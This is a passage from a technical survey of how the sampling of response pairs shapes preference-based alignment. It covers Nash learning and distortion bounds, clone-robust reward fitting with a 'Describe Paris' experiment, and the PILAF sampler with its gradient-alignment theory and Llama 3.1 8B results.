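because the slope is never above ¼ and, on this range, the curve departs from ½ by at least ℓ times the distance from zero. Now compare responses from the Nash policy, with utility u, to responses from the permitted policy that has the highest average utility, with utility v. The Nash policy wins at least half the time, so the left-hand side is zero or more on average. The average of v can therefore be at most 1/(4ℓ) times the average of u, and 1/(4ℓ) equals D(s). The sampling distribution does not appear anywhere in the argument, so the guarantee also holds for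 correlated pairs, provided every pair has some chance of being compared.

Finite data weakens this protection. The error term in the guarantee grows as the rarest response is sampled less often. If each user labels one pair, halving that response's sampling share can quadruple the number of comparisons needed for the same bound. In the population with the 4% minority, 10,000 comparisons would include only about 25 between a and b, so the estimate of a's 70% win rate would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

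The protection also depends on whether the preference model can represent the win rates. Munos and colleagues accept that an approximate model may still depend on how the data were sampled, though they expect the dependence to be much weaker than for a reward model. A network that shares parameters across all pairs could be misspecified like any other model, and its errors would then again depend on the pair proportions.

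The method takes more work to run, because developers have to train a preference model that reads two responses at once, and policy training becomes a game against an opponent. Munos and colleagues' main algorithm, Nash-MD, generates one response from the current policy and another from a mixture of that policy and the reference policy, then rewards the first according to its predicted chance of being preferred to the second. When majority preferences form a cycle, the solution can be a random mixture of responses instead of one best response. Repeated rounds of training may make up for some of this work, because developers can keep adding data to the same preference model, whereas a reward model's target shifts whenever the policy that generates the pairs changes.

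The best version of Nash-MD beat an RLHF baseline in 59.8% of comparisons on summarising Reddit posts, with the large language model PaLM 2 as judge. Munos and colleagues don't present this as proof that Nash-MD is better, because the two methods used different learned preference models and the team did not tune either one heavily.

A good population average can also hide losses for particular groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested this with ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison per person, trained on the comparisons, and used the ratings to measure distortion for six overlapping groups, one of which was the whole population. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.28 for Nash learning, compared with 1.12 for a policy that picked a coffee at random. Nash learning raised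 average welfare in the population but lowered it for several groups. The researchers' method, which serves different groups differently, reached 1.08. The simulated users always chose the coffee they had rated higher. D(s) is infinite in that setting, so these results show that actual losses can be far smaller than the worst case.

### Leaderboards

The same mathematics applies to public rankings of language models. On Chatbot Arena, now called LM Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and ranks the models by their scores. Visitors have different tasks and tastes, so the pooled votes probably reflect a mixture of preferences.

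Gölz and colleagues warn that such a ranking is highly sensitive to which models are compared with each other. Chatbot Arena samples new and highly ranked models more often, which concerns them because the choice of pairs then depends on the ranking that the votes are meant to produce. In theory, the top-ranked model could be much less useful to the average visitor than one ranked below it. They do not show that this has happened, and they leave open whether this way of sampling makes the distortion worse in practice.

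One approach is to define the ranking independently of how often each pair is sampled. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a family of scores calculated from the win rates alone. One is a Borda score that gives every opponent equal weight. In the example with the two-thirds threshold, this score is 0.475 for a and 0.4 for b, however often c appears. The method first estimates the win rates, which requires every pair to have some chance of being compared, and then corrects the scores for errors in those estimates. Even with equal weights, a score still depends on which opponents are on the list.

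### Pairs drawn from the reference policy

The exponential loss requires a large mismatch between the responses that people compare and those that the reference policy produces. If the developers in that example had drawn their pairs from the reference policy, nearly all comparisons would have been between a and b, and a would have received the higher score. Gölz and colleagues asked how bad RLHF can be when the sampling distribution is the reference policy itself. They knew only that RLHF's distortion in this case could still reach roughly s, and they called the question pressing because RLHF is widely used.

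Brodkey and colleagues report an answer from a 2026 paper by Oko and colleagues, which analyses a version of RLHF that clips the fitted rewards before training the policy. This version's distortion is at most a constant times s if both responses are drawn independently from the reference policy, comparisons are unlimited and s is at least 1. Nash learning's guarantee also grows in proportion to s, so in this setting RLHF's worst case is at most a constant factor larger than Nash learning's.

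## Near-duplicate responses: the Paris experiment

When users disagree, the reward fitted to a response depends on which responses it is compared with and how often. Those frequencies often come from the habits of the model that writes the responses. If half of its descriptions of Paris focus on food, then at least one description focuses on food in three-quarters of comparisons between two independent draws. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the number of variants of an answer can reflect sampling and filtering as much as human preference, and that the problem can grow as models write more fluent paraphrases.

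### Independence of clones

Elections have a similar problem. Two candidates from the same side can split their supporters' votes, so that both lose to someone most voters like less. In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman proposed independence of clones as a condition for voting rules. Candidates are clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. Removing all but one of them should not change the result, except that the remaining clone should win if one of the removed clones would have won. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) reports that instant-runoff voting and a few other rules meet this condition, but most well-known rules do not. The Borda rule, which ranks candidates by their average win rate, fails it.

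Language models seldom produce exactly the same text twice, so Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, extended the idea to near-duplicates. They represent each response as a vector, such as an embedding, which is a list of numbers computed so that similar texts lie close together. A method of fitting rewards is robust to approximate clones if, for any set of responses and any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a new response within ε of an existing one has only these effects:

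- the two similar responses receive rewards that differ by at most δ
- the reward of every response already in the set changes by at most δ

This is stricter than the voting condition, which constrains only the winner. The definition assumes that the win rates in the data equal the true ones. With scarce data, labels on a paraphrase would provide new information, so the rewards should change.

### Why standard reward fitting fails

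Procaccia and colleagues use the same pattern of disagreement in the proof and the experiment. The table shows this pattern with the topics from the experiment.

| Share of annotators | Favourite topic | Middle topic | Least favourite topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

In the proof, each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model, with rewards of 4.6, 2.3 and 0 for their first, second and third choice of topic. In the pooled data, romance beats art 64% of the time, art beats food 64% of the time, and food beats romance 55% of the time. These majorities form a cycle, so no single reward function fits all three.

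The proof then adds an exact copy of the food answer and compares every pair equally often. The average win rates, or Borda scores, become:

| Answers in the dataset | Romance | Art | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Food twice | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

Food usually loses to art but beats romance, so adding a second food answer helps art. The fitted reward follows the Borda score, so the top answer changes from romance to art even though the annotators' preferences stay the same. With these win rates, art overtakes romance once food makes up more than 42% of the sampled answers.

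With β = 0.1 and unlimited data, training the policy on the reward fitted to one answer of each kind would multiply the odds of a romance answer against an art answer by about 3.3. Training it on the reward fitted with the food answer included twice would divide those odds by about 2.7. Romance has the higher average true reward (2.5, compared with 2.3 for art), so in this population the duplicate moves the policy towards the worse kind of answer.

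The example depends on disagreement. If all the annotators shared one Bradley-Terry reward, extra copies of an answer would change nothing with unlimited data.

Replacing each pair's labels with the majority's choice doesn't help. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers do this before fitting the reward, which then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. Romance, art and food each win one contest, so they tie. When food appears twice, art beats both copies and ranks above romance, which still wins only one contest.

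A developer can merge exact copies before training. Near-duplicates are harder to merge, because any rule for merging them needs a similarity cutoff, and paraphrases just beyond the cutoff would still count as separate responses.

### How the experiment worked

Procaccia and colleagues wanted a reward model for answers to one prompt, "Describe Paris". They used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini both to write the answers and to act as the annotators.

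For each pair in the original dataset, the researchers drew two topics at random from food, art and romance, with repeats allowed. The model wrote a short description of Paris focused on each topic. The researchers then drew an annotator type according to the shares in the table above and told the model to choose between the two descriptions as that annotator. One type, for example, really liked food, was mildly interested in romance and was very uninterested in art.

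They built the cloned dataset in the same way, but drew the topics from a list of four: food, art, romance and restaurants. The annotators' instructions didn't change. Descriptions focused on restaurants closely resemble those focused on food, so food-related answers rose from a third of the responses to half.

Each dataset had 1,000 pairs. Counting restaurants as food, the sampling rule gives these expected numbers:

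| Comparison | Original dataset | Cloned dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Art with romance | 222 | 125 |
| Food with art | 222 | 250 |
| Food with romance | 222 | 250 |
| Two answers on the same topic | 333 | 375 |

The team converted the answers into embeddings and trained a small neural network to predict a reward from each embedding. They averaged the results over 20 training runs and compared the mean rewards for food, art and romance answers.

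With standard reward fitting, romance had the highest mean reward on the original dataset and art had the highest on the cloned one. The Borda scores predict this change, since food's share had passed the threshold.

Procaccia and colleagues argue that the datasets are large enough that chance alone can't explain the change, but the margin is fairly narrow. If every simulated annotator always chose the topic they liked better, the expected change in the gap between romance's and art's average win rates would be 0.08, only about twice the standard error of 0.04 from the random draws of topics and annotators. Averaging over training runs reduces the noise from training the networks but not the noise in the datasets. Building each dataset several times would give a more reliable estimate.

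### Weighting responses by the space around them

The remedy gives each response a weight based on how much of the response space lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. Responses in a crowded region share that region, so each has a small weight. An unusual response has a larger region and therefore a larger weight. The weights sum to 1.

Procaccia and colleagues illustrate this with a square whose sides have length 1. The dataset starts with responses at three of the corners. They then add a response at (0.9, 1), a near-duplicate of the one at (1, 1).

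| Position of response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

The new response gets nearly all of the two similar responses' combined weight because it lies between the old response and most of the square. Their combined weight is 0.42, a little more than the 0.375 that the old response had alone, and the weights of the other two responses fall only slightly. These changes would be smaller if the new response were even closer to (1, 1).

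The weights enter the reward model's loss as a product for each pair:

−Σ w(x) w(y) · p(x,y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) Σ w(x) r(x)²

Here w is a response's weight and p(x,y) is the rate at which x beats y. The first sum counts each pair in both orders. The last term, with a positive constant λ, keeps the rewards finite and gives the loss a single minimum. The product w(x)w(y) takes the place of the comparison count n in the ordinary loss, so the developer's weights replace the proportions that the generator produced.

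The fitted reward then ranks responses by their average win rate, with each opponent counted according to its weight. If the food and restaurant answers together had a weight of one third, romance would come first again. When all responses have equal weights, the method gives the same result as standard fitting.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones if each annotator's reward changes gradually with distance. Adding a near-duplicate shifts the weights slightly, splits one response's weight in two, and adds win rates close to the original's. Each change affects the loss only slightly, and the λ term prevents a small change in the loss from moving its minimum far.

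In the Paris experiment, weighted fitting gave each topic roughly the same mean reward on both datasets. When the team tried a different definition of the response space, romance came first on both datasets.

### Limits of the remedy

The experiment covers one prompt, and a language model following instructions acted as the annotators. Procaccia and colleagues designed it to show that clones can cause a problem, and they draw no conclusion about how often this happens. They note that a plain request to describe Paris might produce more balanced answers than their prompts, which each named a topic. They also didn't train a language model on either reward, so the experiment doesn't show how one would behave.

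The theory assumes enough comparisons of every pair to reveal its true win rate. In the experiment, as in much real data, each response appears in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses into clusters and treating each cluster as one response. This would give more comparisons per pair, but some clusters could still be near-duplicates of each other.

The weights depend on the chosen measure of distance and the boundaries of the response space. Halpern and colleagues, who include the clone paper's three authors, say that developers no longer have to find duplicates but now have to specify when two responses count as close. An embedding might place two answers close together because they share a style, even if users care about a factual difference between them. With the win rates in the proof, art would still come first if food answers occupied more than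 42% of the chosen space.

Defining that space is difficult in high dimensions. The main experiment used a 1,500-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. To estimate the weights, the team drew 100,000 random points in the cube and assigned each to the nearest response. A typical point in the cube is about 11 units from its centre, whereas two OpenAI embeddings are never more than 2 units apart. Most of the points therefore don't resemble any real description of Paris, and which response is nearest depends on small differences. For this reason, the team's alternative space stays closer to the observed answers.

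### Other approaches

A weighting scheme can also be designed from the properties it should have. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) requires that similar items share weight, that small movements of an item change the weights only slightly, and that the scheme treat all items symmetrically. It gives a general method for constructing such weights in Euclidean space. Its applications include combining overlapping tests into a benchmark, but the weights could also be used in a reward model's loss.

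Nash learning handles exact copies without weights. With unlimited comparisons and no KL penalty, its solution for a single prompt is the mixture of responses that voting theorists call a maximal lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) argues that this voting rule suits language models particularly well. If the annotators in the Paris experiment always chose the topic they liked better, the lottery would give romance 40%, art 20% and food 40%. Adding an exact copy of the food answer would split food's 40% between the two copies and leave romance and art unchanged.

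Halpern and colleagues point out that this protection doesn't extend to near-duplicates, however close they are. Suppose one response beats all the others, so the lottery gives it all the probability. If a paraphrase of it also beats all the others, and beats the original 51% of the time, all the probability moves to the paraphrase. That is harmless here, but it shows that a tiny difference can have a large effect on the mixture.

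Delemazure found a similar weakness in voting rules. With four or more candidates, the three best-known clone-proof rules can all fail when clones are only approximate, even if almost every voter ranks them next to each other. These rules use only voters' rankings, while the weighted reward model also uses the distances between the texts.

### How common near-duplicates are

Delemazure measured clones in a dataset of human judgments about AI-written text. Each person in a group of five ranked four statements that a language model had written to summarise the group's opinions. In 36.5% of the 2,581 sets of rankings, all five people placed the same two statements next to each other, making them exact clones. Random rankings would produce such a pair 17.3% of the time. The Borda rule met the independence condition for 91% of exact clones, but for only 71% of the pairs that at most one person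 had ranked apart. Instant-runoff voting met it for 100% and 85%, respectively. Clones need not have similar wording, so these figures measure clones as voting theory defines them, not near-duplicate text.

Drawing responses from many models may not remove the duplication. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to open-ended prompts. The 50 most similar responses to a prompt came from about eight different models on average.

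Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how much of this similarity is surprising. The earlier work used responses to unrelated prompts as its baseline, and they found that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so only the remaining similarity would count as duplication. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made the responses more diverse.

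A developer can reduce duplication before paying for labels. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which describes the Community Alignment dataset, found that the usual way of sampling responses produced candidates too similar to reveal common human preferences. The paper instead used negatively correlated sampling, which makes the candidates for a prompt differ more than independent draws would, and found that this made diverse preferences easier to learn. The dataset also has 2,582 prompts with labels from at least ten people each, which would help researchers check whether users disagree in the way that makes duplicates matter.

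## Sampling pairs to match the training goal: PILAF

Reweighting can correct pair proportions after the responses exist. A developer who has not yet paid for labels can instead choose the proportions when sampling, ideally so that lowering the DPO loss also raises the average true reward minus the KL penalty. Sampling pairs from the reference policy nearly achieves this while the trained policy stays close to the reference policy. PILAF, a sampling scheme from February 2025, aims to achieve it even after the trained policy has moved away.

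### Pairs from the reference policy

Take a pair of responses with a true reward difference D and an implicit reward difference D̂. The logistic function is almost straight near zero, where σ(z) ≈ ½ + z/4. If both differences are small, the error in the predicted win rate is therefore about a quarter of the error in the reward difference, and the part of the DPO loss that training can change becomes a squared error:

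d(p‖q) ≈ 2(p − q)² ≈ (D̂ − D)²/8

Let e(y) = r̂(y) − r(y) be the reward error for response y. If the developers draw both responses independently from the reference policy, the average squared difference between their errors is twice the variance of e. This gives

average DPO loss ≈ constant + ¼ Var₀(e)

where Var₀ is the variance over responses from the reference policy.

The RLHF objective depends on the same variance. For any policy π, the objective equals the best value that an unrestricted policy could reach, minus β · KL(π ‖ π*), where π* is that unrestricted optimum. The log ratio of π to π* is e/β plus a constant, and the KL divergence between two similar policies is about half the variance of their log ratio. So

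objective ≈ best value − Var₀(e)/(2β)

Both methods therefore choose the policy with the smallest Var₀(e), even if the network cannot represent the true reward. The derivation requires reward differences to be small compared with 1, so that the logistic function is nearly linear, and small compared with β, so that the policies stay close together.

In the three-response example, the reference policy is uniform, so all three pairs count equally and the squared error is

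(2α + 1)² + (α + 2)² + (α − 1)²

Its minimum is at α = −0.5, the local RLHF solution, while the exact logistic loss has its minimum at −0.43. With rewards a tenth as large, DPO's solution is within 0.2% of the quadratic solution.

With a quadratic loss, the result still depends on the proportions. The 10/10/80 split gives α = +0.31, almost the same as with the logistic loss. The agreement with RLHF comes from drawing the pairs from the reference policy.

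### After the policy has moved

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, compare the exact gradients of the two goals at any point in training. Let G be the gradient of D̂ with respect to the network's parameters. Then

gradient of the objective = (1/2β) · average of (D − D̂) G, over pairs from the current policy

gradient of the DPO loss = −average of (σ(D) − σ(D̂)) G, over the pairs in the data

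Drawing both responses from the current policy would make the two averages cover the same pairs. But DPO would still use the error in the win rate, whereas the objective uses the error in the reward difference.

For small errors, σ(D) − σ(D̂) is about σ′(D̂) · (D − D̂), where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. The slope is ¼ at zero and much smaller for large differences, so DPO gives too little weight to pairs whose winner the policy already predicts with confidence. A sampler can compensate by making these pairs more common, with frequencies proportional to

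π(A) π(B) / σ′(D̂) = π(A) π(B) · (2 + exp(D̂) + exp(−D̂))

Relative to pairs with no predicted difference, this makes pairs with a predicted difference of 2 about 2.4 times as common as they are under ordinary sampling from the policy, and pairs with a predicted difference of 4 about 14 times as common. Methods that choose pairs for the information in their labels, covered in the next section, often favour close comparisons instead.

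### How PILAF generates responses

PILAF stands for Policy-Interpolated Learning for Aligned Feedback. It obtains these frequencies by mixing two kinds of pair. Half the pairs are two ordinary responses from the current policy π. The other half match a response from π⁺ with one from π⁻, where

π⁺(y) ∝ π(y) exp(r̂(y)) = π(y) · (π(y)/π₀(y))^β

π⁻(y) ∝ π(y) exp(−r̂(y)) = π(y) · (π(y)/π₀(y))^(−β)

π⁺ goes further in the direction in which training has already moved the policy, and π⁻ goes part of the way back towards the reference policy. Ordinary pairs supply the 2 in the formula for the frequencies, and the matched pairs supply the two exponentials.

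In practice, PILAF applies the same adjustment to the model's next-token scores, or logits. If h is the current policy's vector of logits and h₀ is the reference policy's, the next-token probabilities are

π⁺: softmax((1 + β)h − βh₀)

π⁻: softmax((1 − β)h + βh₀)

where softmax turns scores into probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, and the current policy gives one of them 80% while the reference policy gives it 50%. With β = 0.1, π⁺ gives that token 82% and π⁻ gives it 78%. The change is small for one token but can build up over a response of several hundred.

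The practical version makes two approximations. First, it adjusts each token separately, which does not exactly reproduce the adjusted distribution over whole responses because it ignores how the available continuations affect the total. Second, it leaves out two steps of the exact scheme, which Feng and colleagues call T-PILAF. T-PILAF calculates the share of matched pairs for each prompt and weights the prompts in the loss. That share is never below half, and it would be 73% if the implicit rewards of a prompt's responses followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

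Sampling from π⁺ or π⁻ requires running both the current model and the reference model at every token. A matched pair therefore takes as much compute as four ordinary responses, and the average pair takes as much as three, which is 1.5 times the compute of ordinary sampling. The number of labels stays the same. PILAF adds no settings to tune, since β is the coefficient already in the KL penalty. It also works for two-stage RLHF, with the reward model's score replacing the implicit reward in the theoretical scheme.

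### The gradient-alignment theorem

For the exact scheme, Feng and colleagues prove that

gradient of the DPO loss = −(β/Z̄) · gradient of the objective + T₂

where Z̄ is a positive normalising constant and T₂ is an error term. Apart from T₂, a gradient step that lowers the DPO loss is also a step in the direction in which the objective rises fastest.

The theorem bounds the size of the error:

‖T₂‖ ≤ 0.1 · (1 + exp(2R)) · (L/Z̄) · average of (D − D̂)²

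R bounds the size of the true and implicit rewards, L bounds the gradient of the implicit reward, and the average is over pairs from the current policy. The factor 0.1 · (1 + exp(2R)) is about 0.8 for R = 1 and about 2,200 for R = 5. The guarantee is therefore strong when the implicit reward is already close to the true reward, and weak when rewards are large or the fit is poor.

The error term can vanish only if the policy can represent the true reward. In that case, PILAF can make training faster or more precise without changing where it ends. If the policy is misspecified, the sampler can change where training ends, but some error in the reward differences remains, so the theorem gives only an approximate match.

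A second result estimates how far the trained policy falls short of the optimum, assuming that the policy can represent the true reward. With n labelled pairs and d parameters, the gap is on the order of d/n, whatever the true reward is. This holds for very large n. With 8 billion parameters and a few hundred thousand pairs, d/n is far above 1, so the formula gives no useful estimate for a full-sized model.

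### An earlier sampler for online DPO

Shi, Zhou and Du (2024) had already proposed a similar mixture in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*. They study how quickly gradient descent on the DPO loss converges when each response has its own parameter. In this setting, the policy can represent any reward, and the sampler affects only the speed of convergence.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and exact gradients, they prove that uniform sampling keeps the largest error in a reward difference below 0.588^T after T steps. Their mixed sampler, which uses the policy's implicit rewards, keeps it below 0.611^(2^T − 1). After five steps, these bounds are about 0.07 and 0.0000002. The mixed sampler is faster for the same reason that PILAF's gradients line up. Sampling in proportion to 1/σ′ turns differences in win rates into differences in rewards, so a suitable step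 size removes most of the error at once. With noisy gradients, they prove that the error falls to a small multiple of the noise level.

For language models, Shi, Zhou and Du combine ordinary pairs from the current policy with pairs from two adjusted policies, proportional to π^1.5 π₀^(−0.5) and π^0.5 π₀^0.5. These are like PILAF's π⁺ and π⁻ but with an exponent of 0.5 in place of β, so the adjustment is five times as strong as PILAF's when β = 0.1. A separate setting controls the proportion of each kind of pair.

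They tested the sampler on two sets of prompts, using a reward model to supply the labels and judge the results. The table shows how often each trained model beat the reference model on test prompts after three rounds, averaged over three random seeds.

| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference policy | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Both from the current policy | 78.3% | 83.5% |
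| One from each | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7% | 84.4% |

Most of the gain over ordinary DPO came from sampling responses from the current policy. On Safe-RLHF, this added 5.0 percentage points, and the mixed sampler added another 2.4. On Iterative-Prompt, the mixed sampler's lead over on-policy sampling was 0.9 points, less than its standard deviation of 1.7 points across seeds. Shi, Zhou and Du caution that reward-model scores are not enough to evaluate the method, but they lacked the resources to run public benchmarks.

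Feng and colleagues acknowledge the similar formula. Their main theoretical addition is an analysis covering policies with shared parameters. They left the earlier sampler out of their experiments because it has more settings to tune.

### Experiments with PILAF

Feng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the roughly 161,000 training prompts in HH-RLHF. They first fine-tuned the model on the dataset's preferred responses and used the result as the reference policy throughout. In place of human labelers, they used a reward model, Skywork-Reward-8B. During training it provided only comparisons between two responses. They then used its scores on about 8,550 test prompts to evaluate the trained policies. β was 0.1 in every run.

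They compared PILAF with three other ways of forming pairs:

- ordinary sampling, with both responses from the current policy
- best and worst of eight, which generates eight responses and pairs the two with the highest and lowest implicit rewards
- hybrid sampling, with one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, together with a modified DPO loss that encourages exploration

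In each round of iterative DPO, the model generates responses to all the prompts, receives labels for them and then trains on the labelled data. In the first round the current policy is the reference policy, so PILAF is identical to ordinary sampling. The researchers therefore started every method from the same first-round model and compared them in the second round. Online DPO generates and labels new pairs at every training step. Another online experiment started from a policy that had overfitted a fixed dataset.

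| Setting | Sampler | Reward | KL from reference | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | Ordinary | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 |
| Iterative | Best and worst of eight | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 |
| Iterative | Hybrid | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 |
| Iterative | PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 |
| Online | Ordinary | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Online | Best and worst of eight | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
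| Online | Hybrid | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.07 |
| Online | PILAF | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |
| Online, overfitted start | Ordinary | −3.95 | 39.85 | −7.93 |
| Online, overfitted start | Best and worst of eight | −4.49 | 27.90 | −7.28 |
| Online, overfitted start | Hybrid | −6.00 | 18.20 | −7.82 |
| Online, overfitted start | PILAF | −3.54 | 26.45 | −6.19 |

The objective is the reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence. For hybrid sampling in the online setting, the paper reports an objective of −8.96, but its reward and KL figures give −8.07. Hybrid sampling ranks last in that setting with either value.

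PILAF had the highest reward and the best objective in all three settings. Most of its advantage over ordinary sampling came from staying closer to the reference policy. In online DPO, for example, its objective was 0.69 better, and higher reward accounted for only 0.08 of that. With the overfitted start, ordinary sampling moved rapidly away from the reference policy while its reward gains shrank. PILAF's KL divergence fluctuated early but ended much lower. Feng and colleagues hypothesize that PILAF's wider exploration helped it escape a poor region.

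In iterative DPO, PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. A developer who stopped at that point would need about 40% fewer labels. Generation would take only about 10% less compute, because PILAF would use 60% as many pairs but need 1.5 times as much compute for each one as ordinary sampling.

The experiments use a single reward model for both labeling and evaluation, and the tables give no error bars. The smallest differences, such as 0.08 in reward, could be noise. PILAF changes both the responses and how often each pair occurs, so the experiments support it as a way of collecting data but don't show how much of the gain comes from pair proportions.

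### When the policy is too restricted

The three-response example shows how much the sampler can matter for a misspecified policy. The table compares the policies that training converges to with β = 1 and unlimited labels. The two online rows are new calculations from the gradient formulas, using the exact version of PILAF.

| Training method | α | Best response | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
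| DPO, pairs from the reference policy | −0.43 | 48% | 1.17 |
| Online DPO, PILAF pairs | −0.73 | 58% | 1.30 |
| Online DPO, ordinary pairs from the current policy | −0.87 | 63% | 1.36 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −1.00 | 66% | 1.42 |

Both online samplers improve on fixed pairs from the reference policy, but neither reaches the RLHF solution. Ordinary sampling comes closer than PILAF. PILAF corrects each pair using the slope of the logistic curve at the predicted difference. This works well only if the true difference is close to the predicted one, and no value of α brings all three predictions close to the true differences.

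Shi and colleagues prove that PILAF can fail to help at all. Their example has two equally good responses and a bad one, with true rewards of 12, 12 and 0. They set β = 1, use a uniform reference policy, and restrict the policy's implicit rewards to (x/2, −x/2, 0), with x between −4 and 4. RLHF moves x to a limit of this range, while DPO with fixed pairs and online DPO with PILAF both stay at x = 0, the reference policy. If x moves away from 0 in either direction, online DPO with PILAF pushes it back.

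The calculation at x = 2, where the policy already favours response 1, shows why. PILAF's sampling in effect replaces the error in each reward difference with the win-rate error divided by the slope of the logistic curve.

| Pair | True minus predicted reward difference | Value after PILAF's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Responses 1 and 2 (both good) | −2 | −3.6 |
| Responses 1 and 3 (good and bad) | 11 | 1.4 |
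| Responses 2 and 3 (good and bad) | 13 | 3.7 |

Comparisons of responses 1 and 3 push the policy further towards response 1, while the other two pairs pull it back. In the RLHF gradient, the 11 for responses 1 and 3 is large enough to outweigh the other two pairs. Under PILAF it shrinks to 1.4, because response 1 wins 99.9994% of these comparisons and the policy already predicts 73%. That leaves a win-rate error of 27 percentage points, which would barely change if the true reward difference were 1,200 instead of 12.

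This is consistent with the gradient-alignment theorem, because the error term here is so large that the theorem allows the DPO gradient to point in any direction. Even if we shift the rewards to lie between −6 and 6, which changes no preference, the error bound still has a factor of about 16,000, and two of the three squared errors are above 100. Shi and colleagues prove a similar approximation result for the objective itself and warn that the deviation can be large when rewards are large or the policy fits them poorly.

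This failure depends on the size of the rewards. Dividing the rewards and β by ten leaves the RLHF solution unchanged, but each good response now beats the bad one in only 77% of comparisons. The same gradient calculation then shows that, under PILAF, any small push away from the reference policy grows until the policy reaches the same limit as RLHF, which puts 87% of the probability on one good response and 12% on the bad one. Ordinary sampling from the current policy also reaches this limit, but DPO still stays at its starting point when trained on fixed pairs from the uniform reference policy. The proposition rules out a general guarantee for PILAF, but it does not show that the gap would remain with milder preferences and a weaker KL penalty.

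Shi and colleagues conclude that sampling close to PILAF's distribution may help a misspecified model, but only to a limited extent. They suggest also changing the loss, for example to an online version of IPO, whose squared-error loss doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model.

### Feedback between rounds

Online samplers also create a feedback loop, because each policy determines the next set of comparisons. Chen and colleagues analyse this loop mainly for IPO, which has a simple solution when each response has its own parameter:

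π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(B(y)/β)

where B(y) is the Borda score of y against the sampled responses. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and each of them beats C 95% of the time. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A against B by 1.1 when C makes up 90% of the samples, and by 2.5 when C makes up 10%. As the model stops producing C, it becomes more selective between A and B, although no preference has changed.

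They prove that repeated rounds can make the policy collapse onto a few responses when preferences have a strong, consistent order, or oscillate when preferences form a cycle. The risk is highest when the updates are large and most of the data comes from the current policy. DPO shows similar behaviour in their analysis. They also identify settings that guarantee convergence. PILAF's iterative experiment compared the samplers over only one round and kept the reference policy fixed, so it does not test this risk.

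### Samplers in 2026

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) has the same goal as PILAF but optimises the pair proportions directly, rather than changing how the model generates the responses, as PILAF does. Given a small set of responses to each prompt, it looks for the distribution over pairs that gives the best RLHF objective after DPO training on a limited number of labels.

*AERO* (2026) generates responses simply, by sampling 20 per prompt from the latest policy. It then sends some pairs to a trusted labeler and others to an ensemble of reward models. The trusted labels train both the policy and the ensemble. The ensemble's labels train only the policy, because feeding them back into the ensemble would gradually reinforce its mistakes.

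*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares rules for choosing pairs in online DPO, keeping the prompts, the initial model, the on-policy generation method and the budget for labels and training the same. It finds that random selection is hard to beat. Random selection here means choosing random pairs of the current policy's own responses, the kind of sampling that accounted for most of the improvement in Shi, Zhou and Du's experiments.

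## Choosing comparisons to learn faster: active and balanced designs

PILAF chooses pairs so that DPO's gradient aligns with the RLHF objective, whereas active selection tries to learn as much as possible from each label. The developer trains a model on the labels collected so far, estimates how much it would learn from a label on each remaining pair, sends the highest-scoring pairs to labelers and retrains. The dataset therefore overrepresents the kinds of pairs that score highly. This affects only how quickly the model learns if it can represent the true reward, but otherwise it also affects what the model learns.

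### The Fisher information of one comparison

Fisher information measures how much a label reveals about a model's parameters. Suppose the reward of a response is a weighted sum of its features φ(y), and the model predicts that A beats B at rate q. The information in one comparison of A and B is

q(1 − q) · (φ(A) − φ(B)) (φ(A) − φ(B))ᵀ

With a single parameter, this is the variance of the label times the squared difference in features. For a DPO policy, the gradient of the implicit reward replaces the features.

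The formula comes from the slope of the loss. If y is 1 when A wins and 0 when B wins, one label contributes a slope of (q − y)(φ(A) − φ(B)). When the model is correct, this slope averages zero and has the variance given above. Information adds up over independent comparisons, and the inverse of the total approximates the covariance matrix of the estimated parameters.

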